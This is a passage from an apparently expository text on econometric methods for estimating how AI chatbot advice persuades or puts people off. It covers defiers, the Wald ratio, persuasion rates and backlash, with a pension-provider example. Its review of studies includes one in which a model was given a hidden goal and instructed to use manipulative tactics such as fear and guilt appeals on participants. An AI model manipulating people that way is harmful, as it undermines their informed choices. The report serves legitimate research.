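- Hidden traits explain any link between people's types and their potential decisions. Compliers and defiers who are alike in these traits therefore respond to the advice in the same way on average.
- Compliers and defiers are never exactly equal in number among people with the same traits.
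- Within the nudge-able group, the effect of use is uncorrelated with the share of compliers across hidden traits.

The last condition matters most. It fails if, for example, trusting people are both more likely to be compliers and easier to persuade.

### How large the error is when the condition fails

For nudge-able people with a particular set of traits, let e be the average effect of use and s the share who are compliers.

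1. Compliers with these traits add s × e to the effect of encouragement, per nudge-able person, and defiers subtract (1 − s) × e. The total is (2s − 1) × e.
2. Averaging over all the traits gives 2 × (average of s × e) − (average of e). The average of e is the NATE.
3. The average of s × e equals the average of s times the average of e, plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The effect of encouragement per nudge-able person is therefore (2 × average s − 1) × NATE + 2 × covariance.
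4. The first stage per nudge-able person is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, or 2 × average s − 1.
5. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 4 gives:

Wald ratio = NATE + 2 × covariance ÷ (2 × average complier share − 1)

In the example with effects of +10 and −10, three quarters of the nudge-able group are compliers. The covariance is 3.75, so the error is 2 × 3.75 ÷ 0.5 = 15 points, which is the gap between the NATE of 5 and the estimate of 20.

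The covariance equals the complier share times the defier share times the difference between the two groups' average effects, here 0.75 × 0.25 × 20. It is zero only if there are no defiers or if compliers and defiers have the same average effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen's condition allows effects to vary between people, but for a whole sample with defiers it is equivalent to the equal-effects condition that Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had already identified. When this condition holds, the NATE and the complier effect are equal.

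The condition is more useful within observable groups. In the earlier example of pension savings, the Wald ratio for everyone was −£200, although the NATE was +£200. Calculated separately by age, the ratio gives the correct £100 for younger members and £400 for older ones. To combine these into an overall NATE, the provider would still need to know how many nudge-able people are in each age group, which can't be worked out from the first stage.

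Tchetgen Tchetgen recommends that researchers routinely report limits on these shares. If the message raises use from 10% to 30%, compliers make up between 20% and 30% of members, and defiers at most 10%. Compliers therefore make up at least three quarters of the nudge-able group, and the error is at most 0.75 times the difference between the complier and defier effects.

### A balanced share of compliers

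Tchetgen Tchetgen also describes a stronger condition, the balanced compliers' share, which requires compliers to make up the same proportion of nudge-able people whatever their hidden traits. The covariance is then zero because s doesn't vary, however much the effect of use does. Monotonicity is the special case in which the proportion is always 100%.

A balanced share also lets researchers estimate how nudge-able people decide with the advice and how they decide without it, as well as the difference between the two. If the share is balanced and compliers outnumber defiers, then the data satisfy the inequalities in Kitagawa's test. When compliers outnumber defiers, a failed test is therefore evidence against a balanced share as well as against the absence of defiers, unless the exclusion restriction or the randomisation failed.

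One model of behaviour that produces a balanced share has the message multiply everyone's odds of using the chatbot by the same amount. In this model, luck also affects whether a person uses it, and luck with the message is unrelated to luck without it. Suppose the message doubles the odds:

| | Use without message | Use with message | Compliers | Defiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen members | 80% | 89% | 18% | 9% |
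| Reluctant members | 20% | 33% | 27% | 13% |

In each row, two thirds of the people whose chatbot use depends on the message are compliers. The defiers would have opened the chatbot without the message but happened to be busy or forgetful when they got it. The message raised everyone's chance of use, so the model fits this accidental defiance much better than defiance out of resentment, like Daniel's.

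### Why persuasion may break the condition

Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, could make the same people reject both an invitation to use a chatbot and the advice it gives. The invented figures below show how this would affect the estimate. Each row describes people, among 1,000 members, whose chatbot use depends on whether they are invited.

| | Compliers | Defiers | Effect of using the chatbot |
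|---|---|---|---|
| Less reactant | 120 | 0 | 20 points |
| More reactant | 30 | 50 | 0 points |

The NATE is 12 points and the complier effect is 16, but the Wald ratio is 24, higher than the effect in either row. The defiers reduce the first stage from 15 points to 10. They don't reduce the effect of encouragement on decisions, because the advice they miss when encouraged would not have changed what they decided. A study like this would therefore exaggerate how persuasive the chatbot is.

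We don't know how often the two reactions go together. Harari and Amir tested only offers of help, and Cox and colleagues tested only a chatbot's suggestions. The correlation could also have the opposite sign, as in the savings example, where the message put off the people with the most to gain.

The condition could still hold if the traits that make people defy the message are unrelated to the traits that determine how much the advice affects them. For example, members might defy the message because it arrived on a busy day, while the effect of the advice depends on what they already know about fees. The condition could also hold if the advice affects everyone about equally, which is more plausible for a factual answer about charges than for an attempt to change someone's political views.

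The condition is more likely to hold if researchers measure reactance and trust before the encouragement and estimate the effect separately at each level, because it then has to hold only among people with similar answers. But a short questionnaire measures these traits imperfectly, and each group needs a large enough first stage.

### Matching defiers with compliers

De Chaisemartin gives a condition under which the Wald ratio equals the average effect for some of the compliers. This compliers-defiers condition requires a subgroup of compliers that has the same size and the same average effect as the defiers. This subgroup and the defiers cancel out, which leaves the average effect on the other compliers.

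Suppose 1,000 members include 150 compliers and 50 defiers. The chatbot would persuade 45 of the compliers and 30 of the defiers to choose a low-fee fund, and would change no other member's choice. The message then produces 45 − 30 = 15 extra low-fee choices and 150 − 50 = 100 extra users, so the Wald ratio is 15 percentage points. If we set aside 50 compliers to match the defiers, 30 of them persuadable, the chatbot persuades 15 of the remaining 100 compliers, so its effect on them is also 15 percentage points.

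De Chaisemartin calls the remaining people "surviving-compliers". Their share of the sample equals the first stage, so the estimate describes as large a group as it would if there were no defiers. However, the group is not unique, because any 15 of the 45 persuadable compliers could belong to it. It can also be unrepresentative. In this example, the effect on all compliers is 30 points and the NATE is 37.5, so treating the 15-point estimate as a general measure of the chatbot's influence would greatly understate that influence.

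For yes-or-no decisions, de Chaisemartin proves that the condition holds if the defier effect has the same sign as the Wald ratio and the ratio is no larger than 100 points in either direction. When the ratio is positive, the sign requirement is the earlier assumption that the defier effect isn't negative. In an example with up to 10% defiers, that assumption left the effect on all compliers anywhere between 10 and 60 points. The Wald ratio of 20 points can therefore be correct for the surviving compliers even when the effect on all compliers is very uncertain.

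De Chaisemartin considers this assumption plausible in a study by Duflo and Saez, who paid employees to attend a meeting about a retirement plan. Payment could have put off some people who would otherwise have attended out of interest, but the meeting probably wouldn't have made them less likely to join the plan. The argument requires an estimate that is clearly different from zero, because otherwise we don't know which sign the effect on defiers has to match.

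It is less convincing if defiers also resist the advice. In the example with effects of +10 and −10, the condition holds only if the chatbot also moves at least 5 of the 150 compliers away from the decision it advises. If it moves none of them away, no group of 100 compliers can have an average effect of 20 points.

Another sufficient condition is that the complier and defier effects differ by no more than the size of the ITT divided by the sum of the first stage and the share of defiers. If the ITT is 2 points and the first stage is 10 points, the two effects can differ by up to 17 points with 2% defiers and up to 10 points with 10% defiers.

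A large first stage makes the compliers-defiers condition easier to satisfy. De Chaisemartin simulated 4,000 populations that could have produced a given set of results, including an estimated effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The condition held in 67% of them when encouragement raised use from 10% to 40%, and in 43% when it raised use from 10% to 20%. These percentages depend on how he generated the populations, so they aren't the chance that the condition holds in a real study.

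A stronger assumption also makes it possible to estimate separate effects for compliers and defiers. *It's never too LATE* (Dahl, Huber and Mellace, 2017) uses local monotonicity, which allows compliers or defiers at each value of the outcome, but not both. For a yes-or-no decision, this could mean that every complier chooses a low-fee fund after using the chatbot and every defier chooses another fund, which is hard to believe. The assumption is more plausible for an outcome with many values, such as the amount a member saves.

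### More compliers than defiers among similar people

A positive first stage shows that compliers outnumber defiers overall. Picchetti has to assume this separately because his analysis allows for imperfect randomisation. Stochastic monotonicity is the stronger condition that encouragement doesn't reduce the rate of use in any group of people with the same relevant traits. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (Small, Tan and colleagues, 2014) shows that, under this condition, the Wald ratio is a weighted average of the groups' effects, with more weight on groups where encouragement increases use more.

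The reactance example violates this assumption because the more reactant group had 30 compliers and 50 defiers. Suppose instead that this group had 60 compliers and 40 defiers, and the less reactant group had 90 and 10. The message would add 20 users on net in the more reactant group and 80 in the less reactant group, so the less reactant group would get 80% of the weight. If the advice had an effect of 0 points in the more reactant group and 20 in the less reactant group, the Wald ratio would be 16. The NATE would be 10, because each group contains half of the nudge-able people. The Wald ratio would therefore overstate the NATE but still lie between the two groups' effects. It also couldn't have the wrong sign if the advice moved everyone in the same direction.

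Small and colleagues developed the method partly for encouragements that affect people differently. They studied whether premature babies in Pennsylvania were more likely to survive if born in hospitals with specialised intensive care, using travel time as the encouragement. A mother might live close to a specialised unit by road but have a long bus journey, so living closer by road could make her less likely to go there. A message about a chatbot may also arrive at a convenient moment for one person and a bad one for another. If the message prompts more people of each kind to use the chatbot than it puts off, stochastic monotonicity holds despite the occasional defier.

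Deciding which people count as similar is difficult. Compliers and defiers in the same group must respond alike to the advice, or the weighted average is wrong. If defiers differ from compliers in ways that no other trait explains, no group can contain both. Encouragement then reduces use in any group of defiers, so the assumption holds only if there are no defiers, which is ordinary monotonicity.

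The weighted average can also be hard to apply to real people. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) describes the population behind it as hypothetical. De Chaisemartin objects that some weights in an earlier version of the method exceed one, and that the average therefore does not describe a well-defined subgroup.

### Two invitations to use the same chatbot

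A researcher who expects one message to provoke defiance can test it alongside a milder one. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* proposes a two-framing estimator:

effect of use = (ITT of message A − ITT of message B) ÷ (first stage of A − first stage of B)

Suppose message A reads, "Our chatbot can answer questions about funds, if you would find that useful." Message B reads, "Don't choose a fund until you have asked our chatbot." The effect of using the chatbot is 20 points for people inclined to comply with such messages and 10 points for people inclined to defy them.

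| | Compliers | Defiers | First stage | ITT | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 18% | 2% | 16 points | 3.4 points | 21 points |
| Message B | 14% | 8% | 6 points | 2.0 points | 33 points |

Both Wald ratios are higher than the effect on compliers and the effect on defiers. The two-framing estimate is (3.4 − 2.0) ÷ (16 − 6) = 14 points, which lies between the two effects. Replacing B with A adds 4 percentage points of compliers and removes 6 of defiers, so the estimate is a weighted average of the 20-point effect on compliers (40%) and the 10-point effect on defiers (60%).

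This works only if message A produces at least as many compliers as B and no more defiers. A forceful message could easily produce more of both. If B instead produced 25% compliers and 8% defiers, and A produced 15% and 2%, the two-framing estimate would be 35 points. The researcher can't tell from the first stages alone which case applies. The method also assumes that the average effect for each kind of person is the same under both messages, and that neither message changes how people receive the advice. The second assumption is doubtful if B makes members suspicious of the chatbot's advice.

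When the comparison groups are alike, they cancel out of the formula, and the estimate is the Wald ratio from comparing people who got A with people who got B. The estimator's model assumes that everyone who would use the chatbot after B would also use it after A. The method therefore replaces monotonicity between a message and no message with monotonicity between two messages. That is an improvement if A is B with an irritating sentence removed, but not if A and B appeal to different people.

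*Toggling the Defiers* applies the method to existing experiments, but the results are not strong evidence that it works. One experiment sent letters to 58,168 potential borrowers in South Africa. In the two-framing estimate, applying to the lender reduced borrowing from competitors by 39 percentage points. An ordinary estimate based on the offer of a low interest rate was an increase of 10 points, which was not statistically significant. A reduction would be expected if borrowers substitute one loan for another. But one of the two encouragements was leaving out an example of a competitor's loan, which could itself have affected whether people borrowed from competitors.

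Another application combines two samples of Colombian students, each with a different payment for attending school. Among students who received no payment, 24% in one sample and 18% in the other entered higher education. Differences between the students may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between the payments' effects. Researchers planning a new study of AI advice can avoid this problem by randomising both messages within the same sample.

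### Combining several encouragements

Suppose the pension provider randomises both a message and a £20 payment, so that some members get both, some get one and some get neither. In *Limited Monotonicity and the Combined Compliers LATE*, van ’t Hoff, Lewbel and Mellace (2023) compare only the members who got both with those who got neither. The difference in decisions divided by the difference in chatbot use is the average effect on "combined compliers", who use the chatbot when they get both encouragements but not when they get neither.

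Their assumption, limited monotonicity, is that anyone who would use the chatbot without encouragement would also use it with all the encouragements together. People can still defy a single encouragement. For example, Daniel might use the chatbot without encouragement and avoid it after the message alone, but use it if the provider also paid him £20. Because he would use it with both encouragements and with neither, he would cancel out like an always-taker. With two encouragements, limited monotonicity permits 12 of the 16 possible patterns of response.

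The assumption fails for people who see each extra encouragement as more pressure. If Daniel finds a message with a payment even more suspicious than a message alone, he is still a defier. It is therefore safer to combine encouragements that address different obstacles, such as a payment for the time and a simpler login, than to send several persuasive messages.

van ’t Hoff and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in Malawi that used cash payments and distance from a clinic to study whether learning one's HIV status affected condom purchases. They found more evidence of protective behaviour than with the standard method. The approach is useful for an experiment that has already randomised encouragements separately. A provider starting a new study could get the same comparison more efficiently by giving a random half of its members both encouragements and the other half neither,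 since members with only one contribute nothing to the estimate.

### Reporting a range without an assumption about defiers

If none of these assumptions is believable, a researcher can still calculate the range of effects compatible with the data. For a yes-or-no decision, there are four types of response to the encouragement and four possible pairs of decisions with and without the advice, which together make 16 kinds of people. A computer can find the smallest and largest effects among all mixtures of these 16 kinds that would produce the observed results.

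Consider the earlier example in which the message raised chatbot use from 10% to 30% and low-fee choices from 38% to 42%. The Wald ratio was 20 points. Without any assumption about defiers, the data allow these ranges, before sampling error:

| Quantity | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complier effect | 7 points | 43 points |
| NATE | 0 points | 56 points |
| Average effect over all members | −19 points | 61 points |

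The complier effect reaches 43 points if 8% of members are defiers and the chatbot would persuade every one of them. Compliers then make up 28% of members, and (4 + 8) ÷ 28 gives 43%. The effect can't be negative here, because 80% of the unencouraged users chose a low-fee fund, so the chatbot could have driven few of them away from one. With a smaller ITT or fewer low-fee choices among the unencouraged users, the range could include negative effects.

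Assuming there are no defiers would reduce the complier effect to a single figure, but it wouldn't narrow the range for the average effect over all members. That range is wide mainly because 70% of encouraged members never used the chatbot, so nobody knows how its advice would have affected them. If the average effect isn't negative for any of the four types, the lower limit rises from −19 points to 4, the effect of encouragement. Small and colleagues narrow the range another way, by assuming stochastic monotonicity and a limit on how much average effects differ between people with different traits. If that limit is 10 points, the average over all members lies within 8 points of the Wald ratio, between 12 and 28.

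Confidence intervals have to allow for sampling error at both ends of a range. *A Generalized Fiducial Framework for Partially Identified Treatment Effects* (Cui and Hannig, 2025) provides a method for yes-or-no decisions that covers the complier effect, the NATE and the average effect over everyone. The method repeatedly simulates results consistent with the sample, calculates the range each time, and sets the confidence interval from the spread of the upper and lower limits. It also reports how often the simulated results were compatible with the assumptions. A rate near zero suggests that at least one assumption is wrong.

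### Choosing between the methods

The Wald ratio is the same under the NATE condition, the compliers-defiers condition and stochastic monotonicity, so a researcher using one of these has to justify whom the estimate describes. The two-framing and limited-monotonicity methods require different comparisons, which are easiest to plan before the study begins. Researchers can report bounds alongside any of these estimates.

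| Method | What it assumes about defiers | Whom it describes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATE | Among nudge-able people, the effect of use is uncorrelated with the share of compliers across hidden traits | All compliers and defiers | One randomised encouragement; traits recorded beforehand make the condition more plausible |
| Compliers-defiers condition | Some compliers match the defiers in number and average effect | The remaining compliers, whose share equals the first stage | One randomised encouragement |
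| Stochastic monotonicity | Encouragement doesn't reduce the rate of use in any group of similar people | A weighted population, with more weight on groups whose use rises most | One randomised encouragement |
| Two-framing estimator | One message produces at least as many compliers as the other and no more defiers, and average effects for each kind of person are the same under both | People whose use depends on which message they get | Two messages randomised in the same population |
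| Limited monotonicity | Nobody who would use the AI without encouragement would refuse it with all the encouragements together | People who use the AI with all the encouragements but not with none | A group with all the encouragements and a group with none |
| Bounds | Nothing | Compliers, the nudge-able group or everyone, as a range | One randomised encouragement and, for the simplest version, a yes-or-no decision |

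## Measuring how many people the advice persuaded or put off

Even a precise average effect doesn't show how many people the advice persuaded. Suppose the pension provider's message raises the share of members who choose a low-fee fund by 6 percentage points. The chatbot may have persuaded 6% of members to choose one and put off nobody, or it may have persuaded 8% and put off another 2%, who would have chosen a low-fee fund if they had never asked. The average effect is 6 points either way, but in the second case the provider has a reason to find out why the advice put some members off.

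### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people who take the advised option after the advice, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. In symbols, it is P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0). It leaves out people like the woman who had already decided to see a doctor about her back, because she would have gone anyway and so could not be persuaded.

The same average effect can mean that the advice persuaded very different shares of the people it could have persuaded, depending on how many would take the advised option anyway. If 40% would take it without advice, a rise of 6 percentage points means that the advice persuaded 10% of the rest. If 90% would, the same rise means that it persuaded 60% of the rest. Both figures assume that the advice put nobody off.

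Jun and Lee state that assumption as Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every person, which rules out backlash. They consider it plausible for persuasive messages, which push in one direction. When people choose whether to use the AI, Jun and Lee also assume that there are no defiers. Estimating the persuasion rate then requires the no-backlash assumption in addition to the three that the complier effect requires, which are random assignment, the exclusion restriction and no defiers.

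### A worked example

The percentages below are shares of all the members in each half of the study.

| | With the message | Without the message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a low-fee fund | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Used the chatbot | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Didn't use it and chose another fund | 30% | 55% | −25 points |

The complier effect is 6 ÷ 40, or 15 percentage points. The persuasion rate for all members is at least 6 ÷ 60, or 10%, because 60% of the unencouraged members didn't choose a low-fee fund.

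This is only a lower bound because nobody knows what never-takers would do with the advice, or what always-takers would do without it. The rate is 10% if the advice would persuade no never-takers and makes no difference to always-takers. The rate is highest if the advice would persuade every never-taker who chose another fund (30% of members), and if every always-taker who chose a low-fee fund (5% of members) did so only because of the advice. Adding the persuaded compliers (6% of members) gives 41% persuaded, out of the 65% who would not choose a low-fee fund without advice. The rate for all members is therefore between 10% and 63%.

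The persuasion rate among compliers is a single figure. The last row of the table shows that the share of members who neither used the chatbot nor chose a low-fee fund falls by 25 points when the message goes out. These 25% of members are the compliers who would choose another fund without advice. The advice persuaded 6% of members, so the compliers' persuasion rate is 6 ÷ 25, or 24%. A researcher can calculate it with ordinary instrumental-variable software by replacing "used the chatbot" with "used the chatbot or chose a low-fee fund", which rises by the same 25 points, from 45% to 70%.

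This calculation requires each person's use and decision in the same dataset. Researchers don't always have that. Political scientists, for example, may know how a town voted and how many of its residents watched a television channel, but not how the viewers voted. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, derives the limits for each situation. Applied to the example, they are:

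| What the researcher knows | Rate for all members | Rate for compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's use and decision | 10% to 63% | 24% |
| Overall rates of use and of decisions, but not who did both | 10% to 94% | 15% to 100% |
| Decisions only | 10% to 100% | 10% to 100% |

The lower bound for all members is the same in every row, so a provider can get a cautious minimum without usage logs, but it needs the logs to work out the compliers' rate.

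Some people may also make no decision at all. Never opening the pension form is different from rejecting the low-fee fund by picking an expensive one, so the same paper offers a version of the rate that covers only people who would make an active choice without the advice. If 20% of the unencouraged members neither used the chatbot nor chose any fund, the lower bound for this narrower group is 6 ÷ (100 − 40 − 20), or 15%.

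### The older measure

Economists have mostly used a simpler formula, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of whether Fox News won votes for Republicans. It divides the complier effect by the share of people who would not take the advised option without the advice. Researchers often can't observe that share, so DellaVigna and Kaplan suggested using the share who don't take the option in the comparison group. In the pension example, this gives 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

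*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* objects that this figure is not, in general, the persuasion rate of any group, because it divides an effect on compliers (15 points) by a share of everyone (60%). Among compliers alone, the share who would choose another fund without advice is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%, so their persuasion rate is 15 ÷ 62.5, or 24%. The older measure is close here only because compliers are about as likely as other members to choose a low-fee fund without advice. If most compliers would have chosen one anyway, the older measure would have been much too low.

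The older measure can also give impossible results. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* reanalyses an experiment that gave a random group of people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* and later asked how they had voted for governor. Among 701 respondents, 34.6% of those given a subscription and 29.6% of the others said they had voted for the Democrat. The share who read a newspaper at least several times a week was 56% with the subscription and 50% without it. From these results, the older measure implies that regular reading persuaded 110% of the people it could have persuaded.

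The corrected rate among compliers is 81% (80% confidence interval 12% to 100%), which is possible but hardly more believable. The rate for everyone lies between 7% and 63%, and the paper interprets the gap between 63% and 81% as a sign that people respond very differently. Chance explains the gap at least as well, because the offer raised regular reading by only about 6 points and the first-stage F statistic is about 3. The better formula fixes the mismatch between groups, but the estimate is still unreliable because the encouragement hardly changed use.

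The paper also compares its lower bounds with older estimates from experiments on voter turnout. For one experiment from 2000, the older estimate is 15.6%, while the lower bounds are 4.3% for everyone and 8.6% for compliers. Persuasion could therefore have been much weaker than the older estimate suggests, but not necessarily, because the true rates could be anywhere above the lower bounds.

### What changes if the advice put some people off

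If there is backlash, the compliers' rate of 24% is too low. Suppose 2% of all members are compliers who would have chosen a low-fee fund but were put off by the chatbot. The advice must then have persuaded 8% of members to produce a net rise of 6 points, so the true rate is 8 ÷ 25, or 32%. The complier effect is still 15 points, and the figures in the table stay the same.

If 1% of members were put off, the same calculation gives a persuasion rate of 28%, and if 5% were, it gives 44%. At most 15% could have been put off, because only 15% of members are compliers who would choose a low-fee fund without advice. In that case, the chatbot would have put off all of them and persuaded 84% of the other compliers. Researchers can report the rate for a few plausible levels of backlash, as they can for defiers.

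Defiers can also distort the estimated rate among compliers. If 2% of members were defiers whom the advice would persuade, the rate among compliers would be 8 ÷ 27, or 30%.

The 10% lower bound for all members is more robust. It holds even if the advice puts off some compliers and there are defiers whom it would persuade or leave unmoved. It can fail only if the advice would put off some of the defiers. In that case, the message raises low-fee choices by keeping those people away from the chatbot, and the provider mistakes the increase for persuasion.

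### Did AI put voters off?

Three large sets of experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how common backlash is. All three assigned people to conversations or other material, so defiance isn't a concern, but they differ in what the comparison group saw.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), reports experiments run before elections in 2024 and 2025. In them, 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles discussed the candidates with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates ended up about 3 points apart in the US and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland.

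Everyone in these election experiments talked to a chatbot that favoured one side or the other. A gap of 10 points therefore combines the effects of both chatbots, and it doesn't show how far either one moved people from where they would have been without talking to one.

One result does look like backlash. In Poland, some chatbots were told to avoid facts and evidence. After talking to one that supported Karol Nawrocki, his own supporters moved an average of 3.3 points towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski. Lin and colleagues write that the chatbot caused this change, but they compared the same people before and after, without a group that heard no argument. People who start near one end of a scale tend to give less extreme answers the second time, whatever happens in between. Lin and colleagues themselves give this explanation for a fall in the stated likelihood of voting among Poles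 who had started at 100%.

The regression results also make backlash less certain. Among people with the same initial preference, those who talked to the fact-free Nawrocki chatbot ended up about 2 points more favourable to Nawrocki than those who talked to the fact-free Trzaskowski one. The estimates imply a similar gap among Nawrocki's supporters. The drift of 3.3 points could therefore come from supporters answering the question twice, with the chatbot pushing them weakly in the intended direction. It could also be real backlash, but smaller than the other chatbot's persuasive effect on similar supporters. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a group that had a neutral conversation.

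Lin and colleagues did include such a group in a smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 99 strong opponents, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the proposal were 14.8 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked to a control chatbot. Among 209 strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it reduced support by 5.6 points. On average, both groups moved towards the chatbot's position, even though people with firm opposing views would seem the most likely to react against an argument.

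However, the scale may have hidden some backlash. The strong opponents had all started below 20 out of 100, so a person at 5 could fall by only 5 points if the chatbot angered them, but could rise by 95 if it won them over. A yes-or-no decision has a similar problem, because putting off someone who was already going to refuse doesn't change their decision.

It is also unclear how much reason participants had to resist the AI. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the study, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The study's supplement says the researchers told Americans the AI was neutral. People who think an assistant is neutral have less reason to resist it, so the American results may understate the backlash against an assistant with an obvious interest in the outcome.

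### When the AI did worse than flip cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is easy to mistake for backlash. In the paper's experiments, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using topics in public policy, investment and health. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group talked to an AI with a hidden goal of promoting one option, another talked to an AI that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and the third read flip cards.

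In the health experiments, people chose between two fictitious food supplements. Among those who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted supplement, the researchers counted how many moved at least halfway from their starting score to full preference for it. With the flip cards, 315 of 546 people (58%) moved that far, compared with 300 of 600 (50%) with the AI that had no instructions to manipulate. The AI did significantly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93).

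But the flip cards promoted one of the supplements too, so the result shows that the AI was less persuasive than the cards, not that it put people off. Someone whose preference hardly moved counts the same as someone who turned against the supplement.

There are more ordinary explanations for the AI's poor results. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually effective. In the investment experiments, only 17% of people strengthened their preference after reading cards, compared with 42% after talking to the same kind of AI. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest its built-in health safeguards may have made it duller to talk to.

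The health result shows why the comparison group matters for the persuasion rate. If Y(0) is the choice after reading the cards, then at least 8% of these people would strengthen their preference after the cards but not after the AI. Their Y(1) is below their Y(0), so the no-backlash assumption fails even if the AI put nobody off. A provider that sends its comparison group a good leaflet would have the same problem. It could still estimate the average difference between the chatbot and the leaflet, but it couldn't treat that difference as the share of people the chatbot persuaded.

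In Akbulut and colleagues' randomised comparison, instructing the AI to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 9% to 30%, but didn't significantly change how many people moved towards the AI's position on policy. That gives no sign of a general backlash. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt did go with less movement towards the AI's position, but the study didn't randomise individual tactics, and the AI may have used these appeals when people were already resisting.

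### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between persuasion and no persuasion. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, most participants talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The others talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page.

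The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Because nearly everyone had the conversation they were assigned, these figures are close to the average effects on all participants. In the second experiment, the persuasion rate is at least 19.7%, and it is higher if some people would have signed anyway.

Such a result is consistent with more backlash if more people would have signed without persuasion. If 10% would have, the AI put off at most 10% of participants, so it persuaded between 19.7% and 29.7% of them, a persuasion rate between 22% and 33%. If 40% would have signed anyway, the upper limit on the persuasion rate would be almost 100%. A researcher who wants a precise persuasion rate should therefore, where possible, study advice to do something that few people would do otherwise.

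Hackenburg and colleagues report no test for backlash in their main results. They found that the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and changed opinions mainly among people who didn't. All eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 points. So there is no sign that any strategy put off more people than it persuaded, but each could still have put off some.

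They also found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it changed signing. This calls for caution about the election experiments, which measured preferences and voting intentions. An AI that annoys few people in a survey might still discourage some people from acting, or the reverse.

### What group averages can show

If a smaller share of people take the advised option in a group given advice than in a similar group given none, the advice must have put some people off. Chance aside, a fall of 3 percentage points means it put off at least 3% of the group. A rise doesn't mean it put off nobody, because it may have persuaded more people than it put off. Similarly, a test for defiers can show that some exist but can't rule them out.

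Advice can therefore have a good average effect while putting some people off. *Identifying heterogeneity using recursive partitioning* describes a trial of text messages to Mexican savers. Compared with the standard statement, a message about family security made people aged 29 or over about 0.35 percentage points more likely to make a voluntary pension contribution, and people aged 28 or under about 0.56 points less likely. The method chose the age cutoff by searching the data, so the ordinary p-value of 0.039 for the younger group is too low. A new trial with the same cutoff fixed in advance would be a much better test.

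People who already intend to take the advised option are the most useful group to examine. The advice can persuade few of them, so those it persuades can't offset many whom it puts off. The pension provider could ask members which fund they are leaning towards before sending the message, then check whether encouragement makes those leaning towards a low-fee fund less likely to choose one. If it does, and the other assumptions hold, the chatbot has put some of them off.

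Counting how many people changed their minds is less informative without a comparison group. In the South Korean pension experiment, about 4% of participants revised their choices but didn't move towards the recommendation. They may have been reacting against the advice or reconsidering for other reasons. Nobody can tell which, because everyone saw a recommendation before revising.

### Can recommending an option make it less popular?

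*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant and an algorithm that can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or stay silent. The manager's responses to these three options can follow eight patterns, which fall into four types.

| Type | How the manager responds |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Makes the same decision whatever the algorithm recommends |
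| Comply | Follows either recommendation |
| Defy | Does the opposite of either recommendation |
| Change | Makes one decision if there is no recommendation and the opposite decision after any recommendation |

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that only the "ignore" and "comply" types exist, so recommending an option never makes a manager less likely to choose it. This is the no-backlash assumption applied to both possible recommendations. Their "defy" type, despite its name, is a form of backlash, not defiance.

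The assumption makes design much easier. To predict a manager's decision, the company only needs to know what the manager would do without a recommendation and whether the manager would comply with one. It can then aim its recommendations at the cases where the manager would otherwise make mistakes.

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the other two types are hard to justify unless the algorithm is badly designed, the manager has different aims from the company, or the algorithm and the manager have information that conflicts in an unusual way. They give the example of an algorithm that comments only on bad candidates, where a sensible manager would learn to treat even a favourable recommendation as a warning. They also point out that a recommendation to hire means little if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone, because its meaning depends on the whole pattern of recommendations.

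These exceptions are more common when a chatbot advises the public. A pension provider may earn more from some funds than from others, and members know it. If its chatbot recommends the provider's own share fund to everyone who asks, a member like Grace may reasonably conclude that the provider benefits from the recommendation and choose bonds instead.

A chatbot's reasons can also put people off, even if they don't resent or distrust it. For example, it might recommend a fund and mention that the fund lost a third of its value in a recent crash, which could deter a cautious member who didn't know that. Something similar may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's mostly supportive chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. The assumption is therefore safer for a bare recommendation from a trusted source than for a long conversation, in which people may learn something that counts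 against the advice.

Researchers can partly test this assumption by randomising what the AI recommends. The provider could have its chatbot recommend the share fund to some users, the bond fund to others and neither to the rest. If, in any group of users defined beforehand, recommending the share fund makes it less popular than giving no recommendation, the assumption is wrong for that group.
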